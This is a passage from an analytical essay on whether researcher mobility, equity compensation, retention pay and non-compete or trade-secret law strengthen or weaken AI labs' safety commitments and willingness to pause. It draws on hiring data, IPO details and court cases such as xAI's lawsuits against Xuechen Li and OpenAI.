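| OpenAI | December 2023 | Britain had asked labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | An international AI summit in Seoul was days away |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | February 2025 | The deadline these companies had accepted in Seoul was about to pass |

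People moving from Anthropic seem to have played little part in spreading safety frameworks to other labs. Aleksander Madry, who led the team behind OpenAI's framework, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No senior recruit from Anthropic is known to have introduced the idea at Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic's policy was public, so staff at all three labs could read it themselves.

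Former lab staff mattered more at an earlier stage. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. METR started within a research organisation set up by Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and had also co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences. Their experience helped turn a general worry about dangerous models into a policy that a company could adopt. Competitors may have found the idea easier to accept because it came from a nonprofit that several labs could work with, and not only from Anthropic.

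Governments are the most likely influence on the later adopters. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published within about a week, just before the deadline, and new recruits are unlikely to have persuaded all three at the same time. The case for government influence on OpenAI is weaker, because OpenAI was already working on these risks and Anthropic's publication had given it a competitive reason to respond. Anthropic's example, the rivalry between the two companies and the approaching summit could all have contributed.

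Amodei claims that rivals adopt the practices that attract recruits to Anthropic. This might explain part of the pattern, but the dates don't particularly support his claim.

A lab that adopts a rival's safety commitments may also adopt the exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its safety commitments an exception similar to Anthropic's earlier one, which covers cases where competitors lack equivalent safeguards. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have faced the same pressure.

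Publishing a framework is also much easier than building a group of people who will insist on following it. Meta could read Anthropic's policy in an afternoon, but it would have to hire or train engineers and managers who understood why each safeguard was there.

### Where researchers are going

The most detailed recent figures on staff moves come from Zeki, which gave them to Nolan in August 2026. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% went to three direct competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI).

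The table compares Zeki's figures with earlier ones from SignalFire (2025), an American venture capital firm. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire's retention rate is the share of employees hired over the previous two years who were still with the same employer.

| Lab | Hires per departure, Zeki | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022, Zeki | Retention, SignalFire |
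|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 in summer 2026 | 27% | 78% |

The number of hires per departure depends on how fast a lab is hiring as well as how many people leave, so it is not a reliable measure of loyalty. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although the same proportion of staff left each lab. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because the company has been growing fast.

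Growth doesn't explain the whole difference, though. A lab that grows by 152% in a year while hiring 22 people per departure loses about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start. At OpenAI's growth rate and ratio, it would lose about 21. These are rough estimates, because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they are consistent with SignalFire's conclusion that Anthropic has kept its staff better than OpenAI.

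DeepMind seems to have gained specialists in language models and systems that handle both text and images, even though Zeki reported a net loss. Zeki called it a loss because 19.2% of leavers specialised in these areas, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But about two people were joining for each one who left, so for every 100 leavers, DeepMind lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31. It may still have lost more expertise than it gained, if the leavers were more experienced.

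Zeki Data and SignalFire both have reasons to make their data sound impressive. Zeki Data (2025) advertises its dataset as "the most accurate" of its kind ever created and says it can predict which companies will innovate. SignalFire promotes a data platform that tracks more than 650 million professionals. Neither has an obvious reason to favour one lab over another, but a dramatic ranking brings either company more attention than a cautious one.

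Estimates of how many people labs hire and lose can also differ widely. SignalFire calculated in 2025 that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost and OpenAI 2.18, according to OODA Loop. Zeki's figure for Anthropic that year is about eight times as high. The two companies counted different jobs over different periods, and people who leave a lab may take months to update their public profiles. Anthropic's ranking ahead of OpenAI is more reliable than the size of the gap between the two labs.

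Fortune also reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. If these ratios compare numbers of people, Anthropic's smaller size explains part of the imbalance, since it had fewer engineers to lose. But Anthropic would have had to be about a tenth of DeepMind's size for that to explain the whole gap between them. The figures are from early 2025, before Meta's biggest recruiting drive, and the balance may have changed since.

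None of these figures separates safety researchers from everyone else, so someone who joins Anthropic to train a bigger model counts the same as someone who joins to make models safer.

### Does caution spread, or collect in one place?

If cautious researchers move to the lab they consider most responsible, that lab becomes more careful while the others become less so. Economists call this sorting. It can make one lab look much better without changing the number of cautious people in the industry.

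Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom would strongly object to releasing a dangerous model. If 100 objectors from the first lab swap places with 100 less worried researchers from the second, the first lab is left with 100 objectors and the second has 300. If managers reconsider a release only when at least 150 people object, both labs had enough objectors before the swap, but only the second does afterward. If the threshold is 250, neither lab had enough before the swap, but the second does afterward.

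Sorting therefore does the most harm where a modest number of objectors can affect what a lab does. It also does more harm if the danger comes mainly from the least careful labs, as Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally implies. In that case, cautious researchers who leave those labs for Anthropic may be making them even less careful.

There is some evidence that researchers who worry about AI risks choose labs that share their concern. Anthropic supplied 47% of the signers of Pacing the Frontier, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. But people may also become more worried after joining a lab where their colleagues talk about the risks, and signing is easier when the chief executive has signed too. Counting signatures can't separate these effects from researchers' original choice of lab.

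Researchers' reasons for moving suggest that caution is only part of the explanation. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the prospect of owning shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. People who leave because their lab isn't winning are not obviously more cautious than those who stay. Axios reported that researchers also care about computing power and the freedom to choose their own approach, and that some have strong ideological differences.

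Anthropic's rapid growth could dilute whatever caution its earlier staff brought. At 152% annual growth, at least 60% of its research and engineering staff would have arrived within the past year. An anonymous source told Axios that Amodei was concerned about recruits coming for the money and not the mission. This is a single account, but the concern makes sense because the company's shares were about to become very valuable. If Anthropic attracts many people mainly through pay, it may become more like its competitors over time, even while the most worried researchers continue to prefer it.

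A lab where cautious people gather can still influence its rivals without sending them anyone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, developed a safety policy with outside help, and published it in a form that others could copy. Their departure probably made OpenAI less cautious at first, but it may also have allowed the first safety framework to appear sooner. Whether the departure did more good than harm depends on how much the copied frameworks restrain the labs that adopted them and how much Anthropic's arrival sped up the race.

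Publication has a clear advantage over hiring as a way to spread safety methods, because the lab that developed a method keeps the people who understand it. DeepMind's stricter rules could make publication harder. The Financial Times reported that under these rules DeepMind held back papers that might expose weaknesses in products, as well as papers that might reveal valuable techniques, and finding weaknesses is a large part of safety research. If such findings stay inside the lab, rivals will have to hire its researchers to learn about them, which takes those researchers away from the models whose weaknesses they know best.

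## Do equity and retention pay make commitments firmer or weaker?

Labs pay researchers in shares partly to stop them from taking their knowledge to a rival. If this works, the people who understand a safety commitment are more likely to still be at the lab when it has to keep that commitment. But keeping the commitment may lower the share price, which gives staff who hold shares a reason to hope the lab avoids keeping it.

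### What each kind of pay does

Vesting makes it expensive to leave but also risky to annoy a manager, because an employee who is dismissed normally loses her unvested shares, just as she would if she resigned. New staff are often the most exposed because none of their shares vest until they have worked a minimum period, called the cliff. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a new hire waits a year and then receives the first quarter of her grant at once.

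OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before getting any equity (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). The company presumably had risky research in mind, but the change also protects a new hire who argues that a model isn't ready for release. It also means that employees give up less equity if they quit early. Jacob Coxon, who resigned before reaching Anthropic's cliff, left with none of its shares. Someone with an $8 million grant vesting monthly over four years and no cliff would keep about $667,000 after leaving at four months.

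A retention grant is an extra award, in shares or cash, to someone the lab is afraid of losing. It has its own vesting schedule, so the recipient has to stay to collect it. Such a grant can keep a safety team together, just as it can any other team. But it also gives the recipient more to lose in a serious quarrel with management and, if it comes in shares rather than cash, more to lose when the share price falls.

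Tender offers have the opposite effect, because they let employees who qualify turn vested shares into money that no later decision can take away. McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation* reports that the 2025 buyback was open to people with at least two years' service, who could each sell up to 20% of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million. Former employees could also take part, so resigning didn't exclude them.

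A lock-up after a stock market listing bars employees from selling vested shares whether or not they stay at the company, so it doesn't directly penalize them for leaving. But it delays the cash that might let them afford to leave, and until it ends they bear the full loss if the share price falls.

Once a lab is publicly listed, a researcher who hears that it is about to pause training can't lawfully sell her shares until the news is public. But she can set up a preset share-sale plan beforehand, while she has no inside information. The plan instructs a broker to sell fixed numbers of shares on future dates, whatever she learns later. American rules make most employees wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and directors and senior officers at least 90. If her plan sells an eighth of her vested shares every quarter, she will have sold them all within two years, and each sale leaves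 her with less to lose from a pause.

### Weighing a pause that costs 30%

Suppose a researcher has $8 million of vested shares and $8 million of unvested shares that will vest evenly over four years. Her lab later considers a pause for safety reasons, which she expects would cut the share price by 30%. She may be able to sell half her vested shares before the lab considers the pause. The figures below ignore tax.

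| | Before selling | After selling half her vested shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in hand | None | $4 million |
| Total value of her shares | $16 million | $12 million |
| Her loss if the lab pauses | $4.8 million | $3.6 million |
| What she forfeits by leaving before the pause | $8 million | $8 million |
| What she forfeits by leaving after the pause | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |

Selling half her vested shares reduces her loss from the pause by a quarter, but it doesn't change what she would forfeit by leaving. Suppose speaking up for the pause would make it 10 percentage points more likely and carry a 10% risk of dismissal. On average, the effect on the share price would cost her $480,000 before the sale and $360,000 after it. The risk of dismissal would cost her about $800,000 either way, so the sale reduces the total expected cost of speaking up by only about 9%.

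The cash helps her more if things go badly. If her lab is private and she hasn't sold any shares, losing her job leaves her with shares she may not be able to sell for years. With $4 million in the bank, she could spend $300,000 a year for 13 years without working. Waiting for her grant to vest would help less than it might seem, because many companies top up their employees' grants, so the unvested amount may never fall to zero.

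The pause would also make her easier to hire away, because once her unvested shares had dropped to $5.6 million, a rival would need $2.4 million less to replace them. A lab that pauses might therefore have to issue new grants to keep the people doing the safety work.

A fall of about 30% is plausible. Anthropic's shares first traded publicly at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, down 27%, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). They lost another 8% the next day. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, linked the decline to inflation, new tariffs and the turmoil at Nvidia.

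A pause would bring its own costs. The journalist Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses, while many of its customers haven't committed beyond a year. Anthropic could avoid some of those costs. Either side can cancel the SpaceX deal, which could reach $3.1 billion a month, with 90 days' notice, and computers that aren't training a new model can still serve customers or run safety experiments.

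Anthropic's growth has greatly increased the total amount its shareholders could lose. The company was worth about $4 billion when it first promised to pause in 2023, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, so a 30% fall would have cost shareholders $1.2 billion. At the offering price, the same fall would have cost more than $330 billion.

### What the labs pay

OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The awards equaled 46.2% of the company's revenue. A typical large technology company spends about 6% of its revenue on stock awards before it goes public, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*.

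Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 a month for each of them, according to its filing (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year, but it is total pay, including salaries, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure.

Companies generally record the cost of an award at its value when they grant it, so neither average shows how much an employee stands to lose if the price falls. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, at an average of $2.91. At the $83 offering price, an option at that average price was worth about $80. The article also relays an estimate that up to 2,800 employees, about half the staff, held more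 than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million, so the researcher in the example would not have been unusual.

A pause would affect early and recent recruits very differently. An employee with options to buy shares at $2.91 would still make money if the shares lost 90% of their value. Someone who joined just before the listing could lose most of what she had counted on.

The largest pay offers came from Meta in the summer of 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg was building a new AI lab. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses, though a Meta executive replied that only a few leaders had received offers that large. Wilkins wrote in Futurism that companies that year spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than a billion, to hire a single expert.

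OpenAI responded by reviewing its pay, giving one-off bonuses to research and engineering staff that August, and then abolishing its vesting cliff. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match individual offers, arguing that it would be unfair to pay one person far more than an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick the first. Mills reported in August 2026 that Anthropic still doesn't negotiate pay with recruits. A uniform pay scale has a modest advantage for safety, because managers have less room to reward people for being agreeable.

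Very large pay packages didn't always keep people. Two of Meta's recruits returned to OpenAI within about a month. Kabir reported that another researcher left Meta in September 2026 after a year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Anyone with offers like that is probably rich already, and will find another very good job.

Anthropic's prospectus allowed current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). More shares held by staff and other investors come out of lock-up on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow after the company reports its annual results, and more are released after each set of quarterly results until everyone is free to sell. Pollard's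 *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The founders could sell more, and each of the seven sold about $280 million of stock in the offering. Judging by the total value of their charitable pledge, that was only a little over 1% of what each owned, so they would still lose billions on paper if the stock fell 30%. But $280 million is enough to live on very comfortably even if the company fails, so the sale removed most of the personal financial risk that might have made them reluctant to pause.

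### How Google kept DeepMind's founders

In 2014 DeepMind's founders gave up money for a safety commitment. They turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much as Google's, Lovely writes, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg had refused a contract clause guaranteeing that an independent ethics board would oversee DeepMind's technology, and Google accepted one. The board, which included Google co-founder Larry Page and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, met only once, in 2015.

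DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they were increasingly worried about what it would do with their inventions. They stayed after Google raised pay and stock awards across the lab. Talks about giving the lab more independence continued until Google ended them in 2021, and the ethics board was never revived.

DeepMind's founders had reasons besides pay to stay with Google. Google owned the lab's code and supplied its computers, and the lab was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Founders who left would have needed another backer nearly as rich as Google and would have had to start again without their earlier work. They may also have thought they could do more good from the inside.

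Raising everyone's pay probably mattered more than raising the founders'. A founder's threat to leave is much more serious if a few hundred colleagues are likely to follow, and better pay gave those colleagues a reason to stay. In Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model of worker runs, higher pay makes staying attractive even to someone who expects colleagues to leave. Google's shares also held their value whether or not DeepMind got an ethics board, so employees who stayed gave up nothing financially. The founders had accepted a lower price in 2014 in return for the board, but by the time Google let it lapse, they had already sold the company and could no longer refuse the deal.

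### Do shares keep people quiet?

Direct evidence on this is scarce, because few people who hold back for the sake of their shares would say so. Anthropic's leaders seem to take the possibility seriously. Mills reported that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. An anonymous applicant wrote that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

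The interview question is a weak filter because candidates can easily say the right thing. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. The question may still be useful as a warning, because an employee who joined after hearing it can't easily claim that the company broke its promises to her by making a costly pause.

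In early 2026 Anthropic arranged for staff to sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). TenderOffer.co (2026) noted that employees offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. Many employees evidently expected the price to rise, and the November offering did value the company at roughly four times as much. This suggests that a chance to sell will do little to reduce the financial stake of employees who expect to get richer by waiting, though it doesn't show that these employees would have opposed a pause.

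Josh Achiam's career is mixed evidence on how equity affects safety commitments. In February 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give him, he told Musk at a staff meeting that Musk's hurried plans for artificial general intelligence were unsafe and "reckless". Musk called him a jackass, and two colleagues, including Amodei, later gave him a joke trophy that urged him never to stop being "a jackass for safety". In 2026 Musk's lawyers got him to confirm in court that his OpenAI equity was worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar reported. They wanted jurors to doubt his testimony in OpenAI's favour. Yet in October 2025, while still working at OpenAI, Achiam had publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to nonprofits, and wrote that he might be risking his career by speaking out.

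Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic also had a lot to lose when they backed Coxon's warning, about two months before the listing. Marks said that senior employees are the most worried. If so, their equity hasn't stopped them worrying, even though they usually hold the most. Perhaps they know more about the risks, or are rich enough to say what they think. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was saying similar things, so speaking up may not have felt very dangerous to Hubinger and Marks. Their example doesn't show what employees would do if they wanted to stop and Amodei wanted to go ahead.

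Equity also can't be the only reason labs move fast. According to Fore, Altman owned no shares in OpenAI and earned $76,001 in 2024, yet few people think he slowed the company down. Ambition, rivalry and a belief that the technology will do enormous good can have the same effect as a financial stake.

### Does money in the bank make people braver?

Mills observed that, before Coxon, most researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their labs for years and presumably had vested stock. That fits the idea that wealth lets people act on principle but doesn't prove it, because long-serving staff have also had more time to become disillusioned, and journalists pay more attention when senior people quit.

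Giving up shares can make a researcher's warning harder to dismiss as marketing. Coxon, for example, told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His OpenAI equity may have made it easier for him to leave Anthropic, but he also criticised OpenAI, against his own financial interest.

Vested shares can give people a financial stake in a lab long after they leave. The American Bazaar reported that Ilya Sutskever, who now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, still had a $7 billion stake in OpenAI when he testified in 2026. If OpenAI slowed down for safety reasons, his company might benefit while his personal fortune shrank. Sutskever still gave damaging evidence about Altman, but he was under oath in a lawsuit and couldn't simply decline to answer.

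The money from Anthropic's listing could lead some staff to leave. Palazzolo raised this possibility on the day trading began, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* A 2015 study by the economist Shai Bernstein gives good reason to expect departures. It compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew, and found that listing led to an exodus of skilled inventors, though the newly listed companies also attracted new ones. Many of Anthropic's shares are under lock-up until spring, so it's too early to know whether the same will happen there.

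Cashing out makes early Anthropic employees freer to object, but it could still weaken the company's commitments if it leads many of them to leave the one place where their objections carry weight. Early employees have the most money and the least unvested equity relative to their wealth, so they can leave more easily. Many also joined when Anthropic was small and its mission was a bigger part of the attraction. If they go first, more of the remaining staff will be recent hires, whose shares have mostly not vested and who would lose the most from a fall in the share price.

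### Giving the shares away

Anthropic encourages staff to donate equity to charity by matching their gifts. Early recruits could pledge up to half their grant, and the company promised to add three shares for each one they gave. Newer recruits get a one-to-one match on up to 25% of their grant, according to The Verge. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching gifts could add $53 billion, as cited in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026).

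These pledges suggest that many employees want something besides personal wealth. But a generous match can make a pause look more expensive to the people who care most about doing good. Suppose an early employee with $16 million in shares pledges half. The company adds $24 million to her $8 million, so her chosen charities expect $32 million. If the share price fell 30%, she would lose $2.4 million on the shares she kept, and the charities would lose $9.6 million. If she hadn't pledged anything, she would lose $4.8 million and the charities would lose nothing.

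Someone donating to research on AI risk might gladly accept that loss in return for a safer lab. For a donor who wants to prevent malaria, it could mean thousands of deaths, and she might reasonably hesitate to support a pause with uncertain benefits. Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that all of Anthropic's planned giving depends on the share price, including the founders' 80% pledge, which, as the title suggests, they can revoke.

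Employees of a private lab may also have to wait before they can donate their shares. A source told The Verge that OpenAI had used the promise of equity donations to attract recruits but was about 18 months late in arranging them. In the meantime, staff who wanted to donate their shares had to keep them.

### Other ways to pay

One alternative with a long history outside AI is to tie bonuses to safety goals. In 2024, Microsoft began linking part of its senior executives' pay to progress on cybersecurity, after hackers working for foreign governments broke into its systems. Anthropic comes closer to doing this for AI safety, since Holden Karnofsky expects its safety goals to influence performance reviews. Labs disclose little about how they set individual bonuses, so other labs may do something similar.

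It is hard to choose the right measure for a safety bonus. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon, killed eleven people. Transocean still paid its executives part of their safety bonuses because its accident statistics for the year were good. A lab could make a similar mistake by rewarding its testers when a model shows no dangerous abilities, since the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to test less thoroughly. It would be safer to reward testers for thoroughness, as judged by an outside evaluator, whatever they find.

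Longer holding periods could make employees care more about a lab's distant future. Suppose that going ahead without a pause creates a 10% risk of an accident that would make the researcher's shares worthless within three years. If she can sell all $16 million of them next month, a pause costs her $4.8 million and protects her from very little. If she can't sell for three years and the price recovers by then, the pause costs her nothing, while going ahead would cost her $1.6 million on average, so her financial interest favours caution.

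This works only if the price recovers. If rivals overtook the lab during the pause, she would lose money either way. A long holding period would also delay the cash that might let her resign. British rules address a similar problem by making banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for years, so that the banks can cancel it if misconduct comes to light. Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual before its listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. But staggered releases are mainly meant to keep too many shares from being sold at once and depressing the price, and Anthropic's will all end within about a year.

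Separate pay for safety staff looks more promising. Banks in Britain and the European Union already have to pay compliance and risk staff independently of the profits of the departments they supervise. A lab could do the same by paying its model testers in cash. If the researcher in the example received $2 million a year in cash instead of her unvested shares, she would still give up $8 million by leaving. But a pause would cost her half as much as before, because she would lose only the $2.4 million fall in the value of her vested shares. Paying 300 people this way would cost $600 million a year, about 9% of what Anthropic was spending on all its employees in the third quarter of 2026.

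The main drawback is that safety staff would miss out if the company did well. A tester who insisted on cash in Anthropic's early years would have given up options that later rose to many times their original value. Good researchers might refuse those terms, or move as soon as they could to a team that builds models. A lab could partly make up for this with higher pay, or by linking the awards to the stock market as a whole.

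Cash would also do nothing about the risk of dismissal, which was the largest cost of objecting in the example. A lab could promise that if it dismisses an employee within a year after she raises a formal safety concern, her equity will keep vesting as if she still worked there. Some employees would probably raise weak concerns when they expected to lose their jobs, so someone other than their managers would have to decide which concerns were raised in good faith. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could appoint that person.

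## Can contracts stop a researcher from joining a rival?

A rival can reimburse a researcher for the shares she gives up more easily than it can buy her out of a contract that forbids the move. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Garden leave has a similar effect, but the employee stays on the payroll through a long notice period, during which she may not work for anyone else. A lab can use both in London, but non-competes are almost always unenforceable in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

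### What California forbids

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Its *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In 2024 the state added that courts must void non-competes in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored", so a lab can't make a clause enforceable by limiting it to three months or two competitors.

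The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, also added in 2024, makes it a violation even to put a void clause in a contract. Employees can sue over such a clause and recover their legal fees. Previously, an employer could include an unenforceable clause and hope that staff believed it was binding.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission voted to ban almost all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck the ban down before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025, so each state still sets its own policy.

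Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) has also prohibited most contract terms that make a worker owe her employer money if the job ends. Under an exception for signing bonuses, a lab may reclaim part of the bonus from someone who leaves within two years, but the amount must shrink in proportion to the time she has worked, and she must have the option of taking the bonus at the end of that period instead.

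If a researcher receives a $2 million signing bonus on those terms and resigns after six months, she owes $1.5 million. A rival that wants to hire her can pay it, but if she resigns in protest with no job lined up, she has to repay it herself. The law treats both resignations as voluntary. If she objects to a release and the lab dismisses her, the law lets her keep the whole bonus unless she has committed misconduct.

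The exception covers only bonuses paid at the start of a job. A lab that wants to keep an existing researcher can't safely hand her $2 million and demand it back if she quits. It can still promise to pay her the money later, as it does with unvested shares.

### Google DeepMind's paid waits

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information. Google DeepMind has used non-competes. According to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, former employees told Business Insider that people on projects such as Gemini often faced six-month restrictions, while senior researchers often faced restrictions of a year. Some spent the time on garden leave with full pay.

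Being paid not to work for a year can hurt a researcher's career, because their knowledge and job offers go out of date quickly. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" (quoted in Business Today, 2025).

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director, wrote that staff were contacting him "in despair" about how to escape. He had moved to Microsoft, which competes with DeepMind for researchers, so he had an interest in discrediting DeepMind's noncompete clauses. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that Google defended the clauses as standard.

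The clauses evidently haven't stopped people from joining rivals. Most of the leavers Zeki tracked went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Some worked in California, where Google couldn't have bound them, and others may have served out their restrictions first.

British governments have considered restricting non-competes but have not yet changed the law. In 2023 the Conservatives proposed capping them at three months. The proposal would have left garden leave alone, so a lab willing to pay could still have kept researchers away from rivals for longer. Labour published a working paper in November 2025 with options ranging from a cap to a complete ban, and took comments until February 2026.

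The law is less clear when a researcher moves from London to San Francisco. California's 2024 law covers noncompete clauses wherever they were signed, but an English court doesn't have to follow it and could still order her not to start the new job. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted that a year after the law took effect, no California appeals court had ruled on how far it reaches. That uncertainty might deter a researcher with a year-long noncompete clause from moving.

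### What trade secret law protects

Without non-competes, a California lab must rely mostly on trade secret law, which restricts what a researcher may take or reveal but usually not where she may work. To win under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the lab must show that it had a secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. A researcher may still use her general skill and anything widely known in the field.

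Even the results of failed experiments can count as trade secrets. But if a researcher advises her new team against an approach that failed at her old lab, there may be no document showing her reasons. The old lab would have to prove that she was using its secret results and not her own judgement.

Some American courts avoid this problem with a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets an employer block a move if the new job is so similar that the person is bound to use what she knows. In the best-known case, a federal appeals court in 1995 upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from working at Quaker, a rival in sports drinks, for about five months.

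California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), which involved a sales executive who had moved to a rival lock maker, a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that in California, neither possessing a secret nor being likely to use it later is a violation. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids judges from restricting someone's employment merely because of what they know.

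The inevitable disclosure doctrine would amount to a non-compete with no fixed end for a researcher who knows how a leading model works, because almost any similar job would draw on that knowledge.

### xAI's lawsuits

xAI has tested these rules twice, first against an engineer and then against the company that hired him. Xuechen Li accepted an offer from OpenAI around the start of August 2025. xAI accused him of uploading its entire code base to a personal account before he left, and sued him that month.

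Judge Rita Lin at first granted much of what xAI wanted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices for examination. It also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its offer. Li also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

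So a California court can keep a researcher out of a job, at least for a while. But the court acted on evidence that Li had taken files, which someone else can find and delete. It couldn't have kept him out just because he remembered how xAI trained its models.

xAI's case against OpenAI went much worse. xAI pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, and accused two of them of taking confidential material. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI's early success against Li also weakened this case, because he never started work at OpenAI and xAI couldn't plausibly argue that he had used its secrets there.

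xAI tried again, adding that OpenAI had encouraged Li to talk about his previous work. Lin dismissed the claims for good on 15 June. A contrary ruling, she wrote, could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI appealed in July, and OpenAI asked the court to make it pay more than $1 million in legal costs.

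Even if xAI had shown that OpenAI received its code, it would still have had to prove that OpenAI used the code, which is difficult when a system's own makers can't fully explain how it works. Courts sometimes infer use from how quickly a rival develops a technology. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, the startup WeRide won an injunction after a rival founded by its former chief executive demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another WeRide employee had left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology that quickly. The same argument would be much weaker against an AI lab, because AI labs often make sudden advances.

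A lab may have a better case if it can show that the new employer itself did something wrong. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over hardware secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports Apple's allegation that OpenAI's hardware chief told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to job interviews for "show and tell". OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' secrets. If Apple can prove its allegation, it will have the evidence of OpenAI's own conduct that xAI couldn't supply.

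xAI alleged in its complaint that OpenAI had gained secrets including xAI's "proprietary safety tuning protocols", Beck Reed Riden reported. A lab can therefore use the law that protects its training methods to stop a recruit from sharing a better way of making models safe. The lab may have a good commercial reason to do so, but other labs' models will be less safe as a result.

### What happened when Michigan allowed non-competes

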